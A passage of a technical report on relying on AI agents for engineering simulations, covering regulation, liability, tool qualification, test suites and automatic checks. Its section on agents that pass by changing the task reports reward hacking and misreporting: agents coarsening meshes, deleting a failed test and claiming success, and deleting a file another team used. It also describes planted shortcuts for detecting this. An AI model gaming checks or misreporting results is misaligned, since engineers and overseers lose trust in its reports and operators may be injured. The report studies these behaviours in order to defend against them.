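The final item can last for decades, since EASA generally expects companies to keep the data until the design is no longer in service. A company may store only the final model and its inputs if these fully reproduce the results. An agent's input file meets that condition as long as the solver still runs, even if the language model is no longer available. The company should also store the request and the agent's log, because the input file doesn't show why the agent made its choices.

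The draft also calls for a record of software changes since earlier applications. A company that adds an agent to an accepted procedure should therefore expect to disclose the change.

### Medical devices

In November 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on the credibility of simulation in medical device submissions. Its recommendations are not binding, and it sets no threshold at which a simulation may replace a bench test. A manufacturer starts with the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk, as in VVUQ 40.

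The FDA accepts evidence other than dedicated validation tests. Its eight categories also include data from patients or animals, and a model's ability to reproduce behaviour that engineers already know from the real system. Before collecting evidence, the manufacturer assesses whether the planned evidence would be enough if everything went well, and afterwards it assesses whether the actual results are enough. The manufacturer can discuss the plan with the FDA before spending money on the work, which makes sense if it wants to drop a test.

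The guidance covers physics-based models and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. It therefore covers a conventional fatigue simulation of an implant, even if an AI agent wrote the setup, but not a machine-learning surrogate that predicts the fatigue stress directly.

In January 2025, the FDA published two draft guidance documents, one on medical devices that contain AI and the other on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about drugs. In the drug draft, the FDA asks companies to rate an AI model's risk by influence and consequence, the same two factors as in VVUQ 40. This draft is the closer precedent for a simulation agent because it covers AI used to produce evidence, although it doesn't apply to devices.

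### Factory machines

The aluminium bracket is part of a machine, and EU law treats most machines very differently from aircraft. The manufacturer itself demonstrates that the machine meets the legal safety requirements, in a process called conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) outlines the options for this assessment. The simplest, module A, is for low-complexity, low-risk products and usually needs no outside body. Riskier products need an independent organisation, called a notified body, to examine the design, the production or both.

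If the bracket's machine falls under module A, nobody outside the company has to approve replacing the fatigue test with a simulation. EU machinery rules still require parts to withstand the stresses of use, and they specifically require the manufacturer to consider fatigue. The company therefore has to decide for itself whether the agent's analysis is good enough, and it is responsible if the analysis isn't.

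### Design tools under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. An AI system linked to a product is high-risk if it is either a product that certain EU safety laws cover or a safety component of one, and if those laws also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, clarifies that a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks.

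A simulation agent that stays on the engineer's computer probably isn't a component of anything the company sells. The European Commission describes a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of a regulated product. Its examples include a camera system that stops a robot when someone comes near and software that controls lift doors, both of which work while people use the product. An AI model built into the machine to keep it from running near the bracket's natural frequency could be a safety component, because a malfunction could break the bracket.

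Under the amended Act, a safety component must still be a component. The opposite reading has some support, because the Act states that "AI systems" whose failure would endanger health and safety qualify as safety components, and a wrong stress figure from an agent can endanger someone. But that sentence limits the exclusion just before it, which covers systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or performance optimisation.

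The European Commission published its draft guidelines in May, before the amendment, and the chapter on products gives no example of a design tool. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The uncertainty matters most to companies that sell agents, because providers bear most of the duties for high-risk systems.

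There is still time to settle the question, because under the European Union's amendment the high-risk rules for AI in products don't apply until 2 August 2028. The rules for a separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, but engineering design isn't on that list. For machinery, the Commission has to add the requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028, and they will apply through that regulation instead of directly through the AI Act.

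A company that uses an agent must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, taking into account their knowledge and the context of use. It doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training engineers to recognise silent errors would be a sensible way to comply.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date moved forward by one day in the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). EU product law generally counts each item separately, so a machine sold in 2027 is covered even if the company analysed its bracket in 2024. EU countries must write the directive into national law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not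 yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

If the bracket breaks and the box injures an operator, the operator can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The operator does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A careful analysis therefore doesn't excuse an unsafe bracket, whether an agent or an engineer produced the analysis. The operator's employer can't use the directive to claim for the broken electronics, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

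The European Union's new rules make the simulation files more important in court. Once the operator has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the input files, the agent's logs and the review notes, and to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose what it has, the court presumes that the product was defective.

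The operator can obtain the same presumption in three other ways. The first is to show that the machine did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as the one on fatigue. The second is to show that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances, and a bracket that snaps in normal service may well count as one. The third is to show that a defect is likely but too difficult to prove because of technical complexity, which could easily be the case when an agent set up and repaired the analysis over many runs. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption in every case, but needs good records to do so.

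A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Because this standard is objective, it is no defence that the agent missed the defect. A hammer test would have revealed the bracket's flexible joint, so the defect was discoverable.

Software, including simulation agents, now counts as a product. Whether the injured operator could sue the agent's vendor is less clear. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but a component has to be integrated into the product or connected with it, and the agent is neither. The operator would have to argue that the agent itself was defective and caused the injury through a stress report that an engineer accepted. The directive's recitals also exclude information as such from the meaning of "product", but the directive expressly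 includes files that directly control a milling machine or 3D printer.

The manufacturer's liability to the operator isn't reduced when a third party, such as the vendor, contributed to the damage. Any repayment from the vendor would depend on national law and on their contract, which the manufacturer should read before it relies on the agent. Separate EU rules on AI liability are uncertain. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over whether to bring them back.

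### Licensed engineers and the seal

In the US, state laws require a licensed professional engineer to seal the designs of most buildings and public works. The seal shows that the engineer was in responsible charge, which the state licensing boards' model law defines as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Many states exempt engineers who design products for their own employer, so the analysis of a machine bracket often carries no seal, but the analysis of a similar bracket that anchors equipment to a hospital's structure might need one.

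The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign documents not prepared under their direction and control. The society's ethics board applied this rule to AI in case 24-02, in which an engineer used an AI drafting tool to produce design documents and sealed them after a cursory review. The client then found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI in itself. The board's opinions are advisory, and a state licensing board could take a stricter or more lenient view.

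Direct supervision means more than checking a finished report. If an agent chooses the loads, the joint and the type of analysis without instructions, and an engineer reviews only the result, the engineer has hardly directed the work. An engineer who makes those choices before the run, and then confirms that the agent followed them, has a much better claim to responsible charge.

### An agent's analysis in place of a structural test

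Suppose an aircraft manufacturer wants to use the same bracket and box in the cabin of a large aeroplane. An agent has analysed the bracket's strength, and the company proposes to skip the static test. The emergency-landing rules include a forward load of 9 g. If that load acts in the bracket's weakest direction, the stress at the fillet is about 127 MPa, three times the 42.4 MPa for a steady 3 g. An aluminium alloy that breaks at 300 MPa would not break even if the true stress were twice the calculated one.

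The agent's riskiest choices also have almost no effect on this result. The bending stress depends on the force, the length of the arm and the cross-section of the plate. It doesn't depend on the stiffness of the joint or the metal, so guessing the joint's stiffness or entering steel as the metal would not change it. An engineer can confirm the stress by hand in minutes, then check the bolts and the other load directions. If the company has already tested similar machined brackets, it has a good argument under 14 CFR 25.307 that experience supports the method, based on those tests and the hand calculation, with little reliance on the agent.

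Suppose the company also wants to skip the vibration fatigue test, under the same 3 g at 25 Hz as on the factory machine. The margin is only 10 MPa, and whether the bracket passes depends on the joint's stiffness. The company's experience with static strength doesn't show that it can predict how a bolted joint vibrates. An authority would have good reason not to accept the agent's analysis on its own. The company could instead propose an analysis backed by a measured natural frequency and measured strains, and agree on that plan with the authority before starting.

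On a factory machine that qualifies for module A, the manufacturer could skip the same fatigue test without outside approval. If the bracket then broke in 2029 and injured an operator, the court could order the manufacturer to produce the analysis. A measured joint frequency and a named engineer's reasons for skipping the test would help to rebut a presumption of defect. The analysis would support the operator's claim if it showed only that an AI agent had assumed a rigid flange.

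## Qualify the AI tool before relying on it

A company that lets an agent write hundreds of setups a year needs evidence about the agent as well as about each analysis. It has to know which jobs the agent can do, how often the agent gets them wrong, and whether that record still holds after the vendor changes the model. Developers of safety-critical software have long used tool qualification for this, which means showing that a tool is dependable enough for a specific job before anyone relies on its output without checking it.

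### Which jobs an agent may do

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) classifies uses of language models by the model's autonomy and by how much harm a wrong output could do. It defines four levels of autonomy. An assisted model improves what the engineer gives it. A guided model makes proposals that the engineer approves one by one. A supervised model does whole tasks while a person watches. A fully automated model produces output that nobody checks before use. The jobs below show how a company might apply this classification to the aluminium bracket.

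| Job | Autonomy | Impact of an error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the wording of a stress report | Assisted | Low | Minimal |
| Look for missing values in a request | Guided | Medium | Low |
| Rank three fillet shapes for further study | Supervised | Medium | Medium |
| Issue the stress figure that replaces the fatigue test | Fully automated | High | High |

Otten and colleagues consider ordinary quality management and a plausibility check by a person to be enough when the risk is minimal. When the risk is high, they want comprehensive validation, a fallback and a way for people to intervene at any time.

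The grid is quick to use, but it rates a supervised agent as safer than an automated one on the assumption that the supervisor would notice a mistake. Silent errors make that doubtful, so the company also has to estimate how likely its checks are to catch an error. The car industry's procedure for software tools includes this estimate.

### Three standards for software tools

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers software tools in part 8. Aviation companies use DO-330, which covers tools, together with DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, with software in part 3. These documents were written for compilers, code generators and test programs. A company can apply them to an AI agent analysing a bracket only by analogy, and no authority has to accept the result.

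DO-330 has the most explicit limits. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 tool qualification document*, it applies only where an industry's own standard invokes it and sets criteria for choosing a qualification level. EASA's guidance treats tool qualification as part of airborne software assurance, and 14 CFR 25.307, the rule on proof of structure, doesn't mention it.

*FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a discussion paper on aviation software, explains that under DO-178C a company has to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the tool's output. The same idea carries over to an AI agent that runs engineering simulations, so a company can either check everything the agent produces or show that its output doesn't need checking.

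DO-330 has five qualification levels, and TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on the tool's role and on how critical the software is, rated from A (most critical) to D. The levels in this table come from Rapita Systems, which sells test tools for such software. The last column is the analogy.

| Role of the tool | Level for A software | Level for D software | Equivalent for the bracket |
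|---|---|---|---|
| Its output enters the product and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | The agent thins the plate and its geometry goes to the workshop |
| It could miss an error, and the company drops other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | The agent's stress figure replaces the fatigue test |
| It could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | The agent repeats an analysis that an engineer has also done |

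An agent that runs the whole design loop both inserts errors and fails to find them, so the strictest row should apply. The middle row looks too lenient for the bracket because the dropped test may have been the last check before the part reached the customer.

IEC 61508-3 sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools can't affect the finished software, T2 tools could miss an error in it, and T3 tools could insert one. According to *Tool Qualification*, an anonymous web guide, T2 and T3 tools need qualification. However, "qualification" can have different meanings. *FTP 1055 Rev 3* notes that IEC 61508 uses the word for a level of quality that a tool has before anyone uses it.

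### Working the ISO 26262 table for an agent

Under ISO 26262, a company rates a tool's impact and the chance of catching its errors. Tool impact is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could not affect safety, and TI2 otherwise. For tool error detection, Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* defines TD1 as high confidence that an error will be prevented or detected, TD2 as medium confidence, and TD3 as everything else. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, TI1 always gives TCL1, while TI2 gives TCL1 with TD1, TCL2 with TD2, and TCL3 with TD3. A tool rated TCL1 needs no qualification.

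An agent that writes the bracket's setup is rated TI2, because a wrong joint stiffness could let a weak bracket into production. Its level then depends only on what happens after the agent finishes. These ratings are illustrative.

| Later checks | Detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer traces every input to its source and measures the natural frequency and strain on real brackets | TD1 | TCL1 |
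| An engineer compares the setup with the request and does a hand calculation | TD2 | TCL2 |
| An engineer reads the agent's report and the solver log | TD3 | TCL3 |

In the factory study by Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, the automatic build-and-run test caught none of the 30 silent errors, behavioural checks written with hindsight caught about half, and comparison with reference models caught all of them. These results suggest that only comparison with reference models would justify a good rating, TD1. A company should also rate each kind of error separately and use the worst rating, because a hand calculation that reveals the wrong metal may still miss a flange wrongly modelled as rigid if it makes the same assumption.

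The agent's tool confidence level (TCL) depends on how likely its errors are to be detected, so removing a check can change the level immediately. If a company never qualified the agent because a shaker test followed every analysis, the agent becomes an unqualified TCL3 tool as soon as the company drops the test.

TCL2 and TCL3 tools can be qualified by four methods, and how strongly the standard recommends each depends on the safety level of the function under development, according to itemis' *Tool qualification*. The methods are confidence from past use, assessment of how the vendor developed the tool, validation by testing, and development to a safety standard. For a commercial language model, an engineering company is left with testing. It has little access to how the vendor trained the model, and past use is weak evidence when errors are silent, because a thousand uneventful analyses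 may include many wrong ones that nobody noticed.

Specialists disagree on whether testing can work for AI. Slides from a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical Linux, argue that AI results are probabilistic and fit poorly with a process designed for predictable tools. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the standards change. Validas, which sells tool qualification and so has an interest in the answer, argues in *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* that companies can already apply ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to AI agents used as tools.

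Both have a point. The classification works for any tool, because impact and detection don't depend on how the tool functions, but an AI agent is harder to test. A compiler that translates a test program correctly today will do the same tomorrow, so one pass is enough for that case. An agent may pass once and fail the next time, so the company has to estimate a failure rate. New standards may eventually help. As of June, a draft of ISO 22440 had an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), and an aviation standard on AI, ED-324, was due at the end of 2026.

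### Building a qualification suite

A qualification suite is a set of test cases with known answers that represents the work the agent will do. The company builds and runs it as follows:

1. Write down the scope, for example strength and vibration analysis of machined aluminium brackets with bolted joints, in one named solver.
2. Draw cases at random from finished jobs within that scope, and keep each request as the customer or designer originally worded it.
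3. Establish a reference answer for each case from measurements or an independently checked reference model.
4. Store the answers where the agent can't reach them.
5. Fix the pass criteria and the number of runs before the first run.
6. Run every case in a fresh session, more than once.
7. Let a separate program extract the quantity of interest from the model the agent leaves behind, and ignore the agent's own report.
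8. Add requests that a good engineer would query or refuse.

Selecting jobs at random avoids favouring the ones that went well, which people tend to remember. Keeping the original wording of each request preserves the gaps that the agent will meet in practice.

If the test cases are old jobs, an agent with access to the company's file server may find the original report and the answers in it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. The suite should therefore run in an isolated folder without access to the archive.

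The tolerance should be based on the design decision. The bracket has a margin of 10 MPa, so a company might accept a calculated stress within 2 MPa, or about 3%, of the reference. Where results vary randomly, as in factory models, the comparison has to allow for that. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira ran each model 100 times and passed it only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference from the reference lay inside the tolerance. They calibrated the test so that a correct model would pass at least 95% of the time. Before designing the agent's interface, they also sealed four of the 18 tasks by publishing a digital fingerprint of the text. This was to prevent them from tuning the interface to those tasks or altering the tasks later.

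A company's test suite should also check whether the agent recognizes ambiguous and impossible requests. One case could give the bracket's 3 g load without a frequency, and another could demand a stress below 70 MPa with a plate too thin to achieve it. The agent passes if it asks for clarification or reports that the request can't be met. The factory agents never asked a question, but their sessions were non-interactive, so nobody could have answered. The suite should therefore supply scripted replies, so that evaluators can distinguish an agent that doesn't ask from one that has nobody to ask. It should also include complete requests, because otherwise an agent that queries everything would score well.

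Giving some of the cases to engineers provides a useful baseline. Under DO-178C, a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, according to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. However, few companies know how often their own analysts get a setup wrong. When Pernas-Álvarez built two of the factory tasks by hand, both models at first contained a data-entry error, a mean time typed into a field for a rate.

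### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent gets a case wrong with probability p, independently on each run. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 runs without a failure, this gives about 1%. A short trial shows much less. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira use the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that also works for small samples. After n successes in n runs, its lower limit for the success rate is n/(n + 1.96²), or 84% for 20 runs. The formula above would give 86%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between both sides.

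| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Upper limit of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% |

Demanding a perfect record also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the company allows one failure, it needs 473 runs to support the same 1% bound. It has to set the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand, because extending a test until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

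Even a 1% failure rate means 20 wrong results a year for the later checks to catch in a company that runs 2,000 analyses annually.

The calculation assumes independent runs, and repeated runs of the same case usually aren't. Suppose the suite has ten cases and the agent runs each 30 times. If it always handles a given case in the same way, the repeats add nothing. The company then has ten observations, and a clean record bounds the failure rate at only 26%. Most agents fall between this extreme and full independence. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for such clusters,

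effective runs = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of cases, m the number of runs of each, and ρ the correlation between runs of the same case. With ρ = 0.5, ten cases run 30 times are worth about 19 independent runs, while 100 cases run three times are worth 150.

The factory results show how much one task can affect a success rate. Claude Opus 5.5 built valid models in 77 of 84 attempts (92%) at the 14 main tasks, but in only 16 of 24 (67%) at the four sealed ones. Six of the eight failures on the sealed tasks came from the ambiguous request about doubled demand. Without that task, the agent succeeded in 16 of 18 attempts (89%), so the lower sealed score is weak evidence that the interface suited the familiar tasks.

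So a company should focus on adding cases, with two or three runs of each to expose random slips. The cases also have to differ in ways that matter, since 300 brackets with the same joint test only one assumption about joints. Producing 300 trustworthy reference answers usually costs far more than running the agent. Attempts at the factory tasks typically cost about a dollar each, so 300 attempts would cost around $300, plus solver time for heavier analyses. A small company may have to settle for 60 cases, accept a bound of about 5%, and keep the later checks that such a rate requires.

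### Agents that pass by changing the task

An agent can also pass a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose, which AI researchers call reward hacking. If the bracket task ends when the stress falls below 70 MPa, the agent could pass by coarsening the mesh at the fillet, reducing the load or reading the stress somewhere else. Its score would then be weak evidence of the quality of its work, because the test measured its ability to satisfy the scoring program.

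AI models differ enormously in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was using.

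The small differences near the top are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval, 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's figure.

A company can use these rates to decide which models to test first, but not to predict how often an agent will cheat on a stress analysis. The scenarios aren't engineering simulations, and an agent's tendency to cheat depends on the task, the instructions and the tools. Cheating could also be harder to recognise in simulation, where mesh size and convergence limits are legitimate choices that change the answer. Detection is also imperfect. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

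The behaviour also occurs in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. An engineering agent could similarly delete a failed mesh-refinement check and report success.

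Companies can measure this on their own tasks by planting shortcuts that leave a trace. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into programming tasks so that a program can identify cheating without a human or AI judge. For the bracket, the test folder could contain an old results file for a heavier version, with a stress of 52 MPa. An agent that reports 52 MPa has probably copied it from that file. The suite should also include brackets that fail. The scoring program should compare the loads, geometry and limits with protected copies, and count a run as a failure if the agent changed any of them without permission, even if the final number is right.

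### Versions, changes and withdrawal of approval

Approval covers one configuration for one kind of work. A qualification plan under ISO 26262 names the tool, its configuration, its use case and the environment in which it runs (Bagnara, *The Qualification of Software Tools*). For a simulation agent, that means naming the exact model version, rather than an alias that always points to the vendor's latest model, along with the prompt, the software harness, the solver version, the templates and tutorials, and the limit on repair attempts.

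Small changes to the tool's setup can affect its results as much as a new model. For example, Shi and Zhang's best agent passed many more flow cases once it had to read a tutorial. The company should therefore rerun the suite after any update to the model, prompt, solver or templates.

Aviation companies can sometimes reuse an earlier qualification by analysing what a change affects. *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) explores this approach for test equipment. The approach works when engineers can trace the altered code to the functions that use it. Nobody can trace a new language model's behaviour in that way, so a model update needs the full suite. After a solver update, the company can first rerun stored input files without the agent, so that any difference in the results comes from the solver.

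Comparing the old and new versions case by case reveals more than comparing totals. If both pass 290 of 300 cases, the new one may still fail ten that the old one passed, and engineers should review those ten. A statistical test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two versions perform equally well. Opus 5.5 built 46 valid factory models out of 54 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 built 43. Chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.45), but 54 pairs are too few to rule out a real difference. The new version should have to meet the original pass criteria regardless of how it compares with the old one.

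Each rerun makes the test suite slightly less reliable as a check, because engineers adjust the prompt to fix the cases that failed. Replacing some cases with recent jobs each time keeps some cases in the suite that the prompt has not been adjusted to fit.

A company also needs rules for withdrawing approval. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lets software developers keep using older processes, including tool qualification, if those processes have no known deficiencies and have already served for software at least as critical. Similar conditions suit an agent. The company should suspend approval if:

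- someone finds a silent error in released work
- the agent alters a task or misreports a result
- the vendor changes or retires the model
- the company drops a check on which the agent's classification relied
- requests drift outside the written scope, for example from aluminium brackets to bonded composite ones

During a suspension, the agent can still draft setups if an engineer checks each one in full. If an error in released work caused the suspension, someone must also find every earlier result from the same configuration, starting with those where no later test would have caught the mistake.

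## Check each setup and each run automatically

Even a qualified agent gets some setups wrong, so a company also needs acceptance checks, which are automatic tests that every setup and result must pass before anyone uses it. A computer can apply them to thousands of analyses with little effort. But each check finds only certain errors, and a simulation can pass most of them without addressing the right question.

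### Six checks in order

The checks follow the work from the input file to the reported number.

| Check | What the program compares | An error it finds on the bracket | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input format | The file with the solver's rules | A misspelt material command | Steel in place of aluminium |
| Physical admissibility | Values with physical limits and with each other | A negative density | A stiffness of 200 GPa, which is normal for steel |
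| Fidelity to the request | The setup with what the engineer asked for | Steel in place of aluminium, or a steady load in place of vibration | A condition that the request leaves out, such as the joint's stiffness |
| Completed execution | The log and saved files with the planned steps | A run that stopped at 80% of the load | Any mistake in a setup that the solver can solve |
| Conservation and plausible behaviour | The results with physical laws and expected trends | Support forces that don't balance the load | A balanced response to the wrong load |
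| Fidelity of the output | The reported number with the saved results and the request | The stress in the middle of the plate, reported as the stress at the fillet | A correctly extracted number from a wrong model |

The checks on format, admissibility and fidelity to the request run before the solver starts, so a failure wastes seconds instead of hours. They can also find errors that have no visible effect on the results.

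Admissibility rules are easy to write, but they let many wrong inputs through. *PDE-Agents*, a system for heat-flow simulations, applies nine fixed rules before each simulation. They flag a two-dimensional mesh with fewer than ten cells in either direction, an empty list of boundary conditions, and a conductivity, density or heat capacity that is zero or negative. Any positive property value passes, so the rules can't detect values that belong to the wrong metal. This matters because the language model makes up values it doesn't know. In a test with three fictional materials, the system scored 1.00 for the accuracy of its material data when it could look up the properties in a database, and 0.34 when it couldn't.

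### Dividing the work between a language model and fixed code

*Reliability by Architecture* is the most detailed study of a full sequence of checks. In it, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi of Stanford University simulated underground carbon dioxide storage. Their solver, GEOS, calculates how fluids flow through porous rock and how the rock deforms. Its input format has about 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes, and changes between releases, so a language model can easily write commands that no longer exist.

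Taverniers and colleagues used the language model for the tasks that need interpretation and left the rest to ordinary code, which does the same thing every time.

| Stage | Language model | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Extracts the requested values from the text | Finds and ranks similar input files |
| Setup | Chooses how to build the geometry and writes the parts that no rule covers | Sizes the mesh, assigns materials to regions, converts units, and calculates starting pressures and well settings |
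| Repair | Reads the error log and proposes an edit if no standard correction exists | Applies standard corrections, checks every edit and limits the number of attempts |
| Results | Can write a summary | Extracts the numbers and runs the checks |

The system accepts a simulation only if every applicable check passes and at least one physics check applies. A warning, a missing file or an error in the checking program blocks acceptance. Without this rule, a check that couldn't read its data might count as passed.

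Taverniers and colleagues used two flow problems to find out which parts of the system mattered. In one, a plume of carbon dioxide already underground rises through the rock. In the other, one well injects fluid and another removes it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each problem ten times in each of four configurations, 80 attempts in all, with repair turned off.

| Configuration | Valid input format | Accepted simulations |
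|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With fixed code that also corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With fixed code that also calculates the starting state and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation and examples completely solved the format problem, but none of the resulting simulations was acceptable. Even with the structural corrections, all ten plume attempts missed the requested starting pressure and temperature. In nine of the ten two-well attempts, the well pressures were wrong relative to the pressure in the rock, and the tenth stopped at a pressure limit before the run. The language model had been writing plausible numbers for these values, but a short program can calculate them exactly from the fluid's density and the depth.

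The structural corrections were also needed, although they appear useless in the table. Taverniers and colleagues ran 20 saved input files with the calculated starting state and controls. Nine passed without the structural corrections, and all 20 passed with them. The 11 failed runs all stopped before the first time step, most of them because the file lacked a pressure calculation that the well controls depend on.

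The final score of 20 out of 20 is limited evidence of reliability, because twenty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 16%. The two test problems had also guided the development of the rules, so the score doesn't show how the system would handle a new problem. The same team wrote both the code that builds the setup and the checks applied to it. A harder case with three geological faults also passed, in 10.9 minutes, but no fault slipped or opened, so the run didn't test how the model handles either behavior. Taverniers and colleagues have not established that the results of their coupled flow-and-rock cases hold on finer meshes, and all the accepted setups came from one language model.

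Fixed code also has to be rewritten for each new kind of problem. Taverniers and colleagues tested the approach in OpenFOAM on a heat-transfer case that needs 56 consistent files. The language model produced no runnable case in five attempts, even with a complete working example to copy. Once fixed templates supplied the missing files, all five ran. On two simpler cases of a collapsing water column, where the model had written instructions but no example files, fixed code raised the pass rate from 10% to only 50% and 60%.

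### Simulations that obey physics and answer another question

During development, Taverniers and colleagues asked for a simulation that injected 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitored the site without injection until day 3,650. The generated setups injected 5 or 10 kg per second and kept injecting during the monitoring period. The mass-balance check passed every time because the stored mass grew by exactly the amount the simulated wells injected. Injecting 10 kg per second until day 3,650 would store 12.5 times the requested mass without violating any physical law.

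Two fidelity checks now cover this error. Before the run, the program compares the rate and dates in the input file with the request. After the run, it checks that the stored mass is within 1% of the requested 252,288,000 kg when injection ends and stays constant from then on. Fixed code also writes the injection schedule. Five new runs passed all the checks.

Taverniers and colleagues then planted seven errors in a valid setup, one at a time, and switched off the checks that come before the run. Four errors, including a negative stiffness, made the solver stop. A porosity of 1.8, which would mean that the pores take up more than the whole volume of the rock, ran to the end but failed the physics checks. The other two passed:

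- A negative density for the solid rock went unnoticed because the density check after the run reads the density of the fluid. The normal check before the run rejects it.
- The caprock, the layer that is supposed to keep the gas in, had the permeability of the storage rock below it. The value is perfectly normal for rock, and over the simulated period the checked results matched those of the correct model.

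The caprock error shows that a fidelity check has to match each value to the right part of the model. One of the system's checks compares the requested permeability with the values in the input file and passes if any of them is within a factor of 12. This catches a unit error but could miss the swapped caprock, because the storage rock still has the right value. A similar check on the bracket would confirm only that aluminium appears somewhere in the file, not that it is assigned to the bracket.

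Numerical settings can cause the same problem. Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step a thousand times longer and switched off a safeguard in the solver. The run finished and passed the physics checks, but some results differed from the original run's by up to 8.6%. Only the comparison with the original run revealed this. An engineer without a trusted run for comparison would need to refine the mesh and time steps instead.

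In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much each check adds for programs that a language model had written for OrcaFlex, which simulates mooring lines, pipelines and lifting at sea. They inspected 100 programs by hand and found 48 valid and 52 invalid.

| Automatic test | Invalid programs accepted | Valid programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 22 | 0 |
| It runs and the model's inputs match the task | 6 | 0 |
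| All input, process and output checks | 0 | 0 |

Of the 70 programs that ran, 22 were wrong. Sixteen had the wrong model. In some, the hoisting lines were 55 mm thick instead of 70 mm and a little over half as stiff as specified. In one of these, the load touched the seabed almost a second too early and the peak contact force was 37% too high. The other six had the right model but extracted the result incorrectly. One, for example, gave a restoring force of +607 kN instead of −607 kN.

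For these checks, Xue and colleagues reloaded the saved model to read the settings that the solver had actually used, rather than relying on the program's text. They also recalculated the requested quantities from the saved results. Both steps would work on a new design, but the final comparison with a reference answer wouldn't, so an engineering company shouldn't expect the perfect score in the last row. The comparison also needed more than a direct match of raw outputs, which wrongly rejected 13 valid programs. Ten of them differed only in labels, and two gave the same direction as an angle near 0° instead of 360°.

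### Repairs that delete the question

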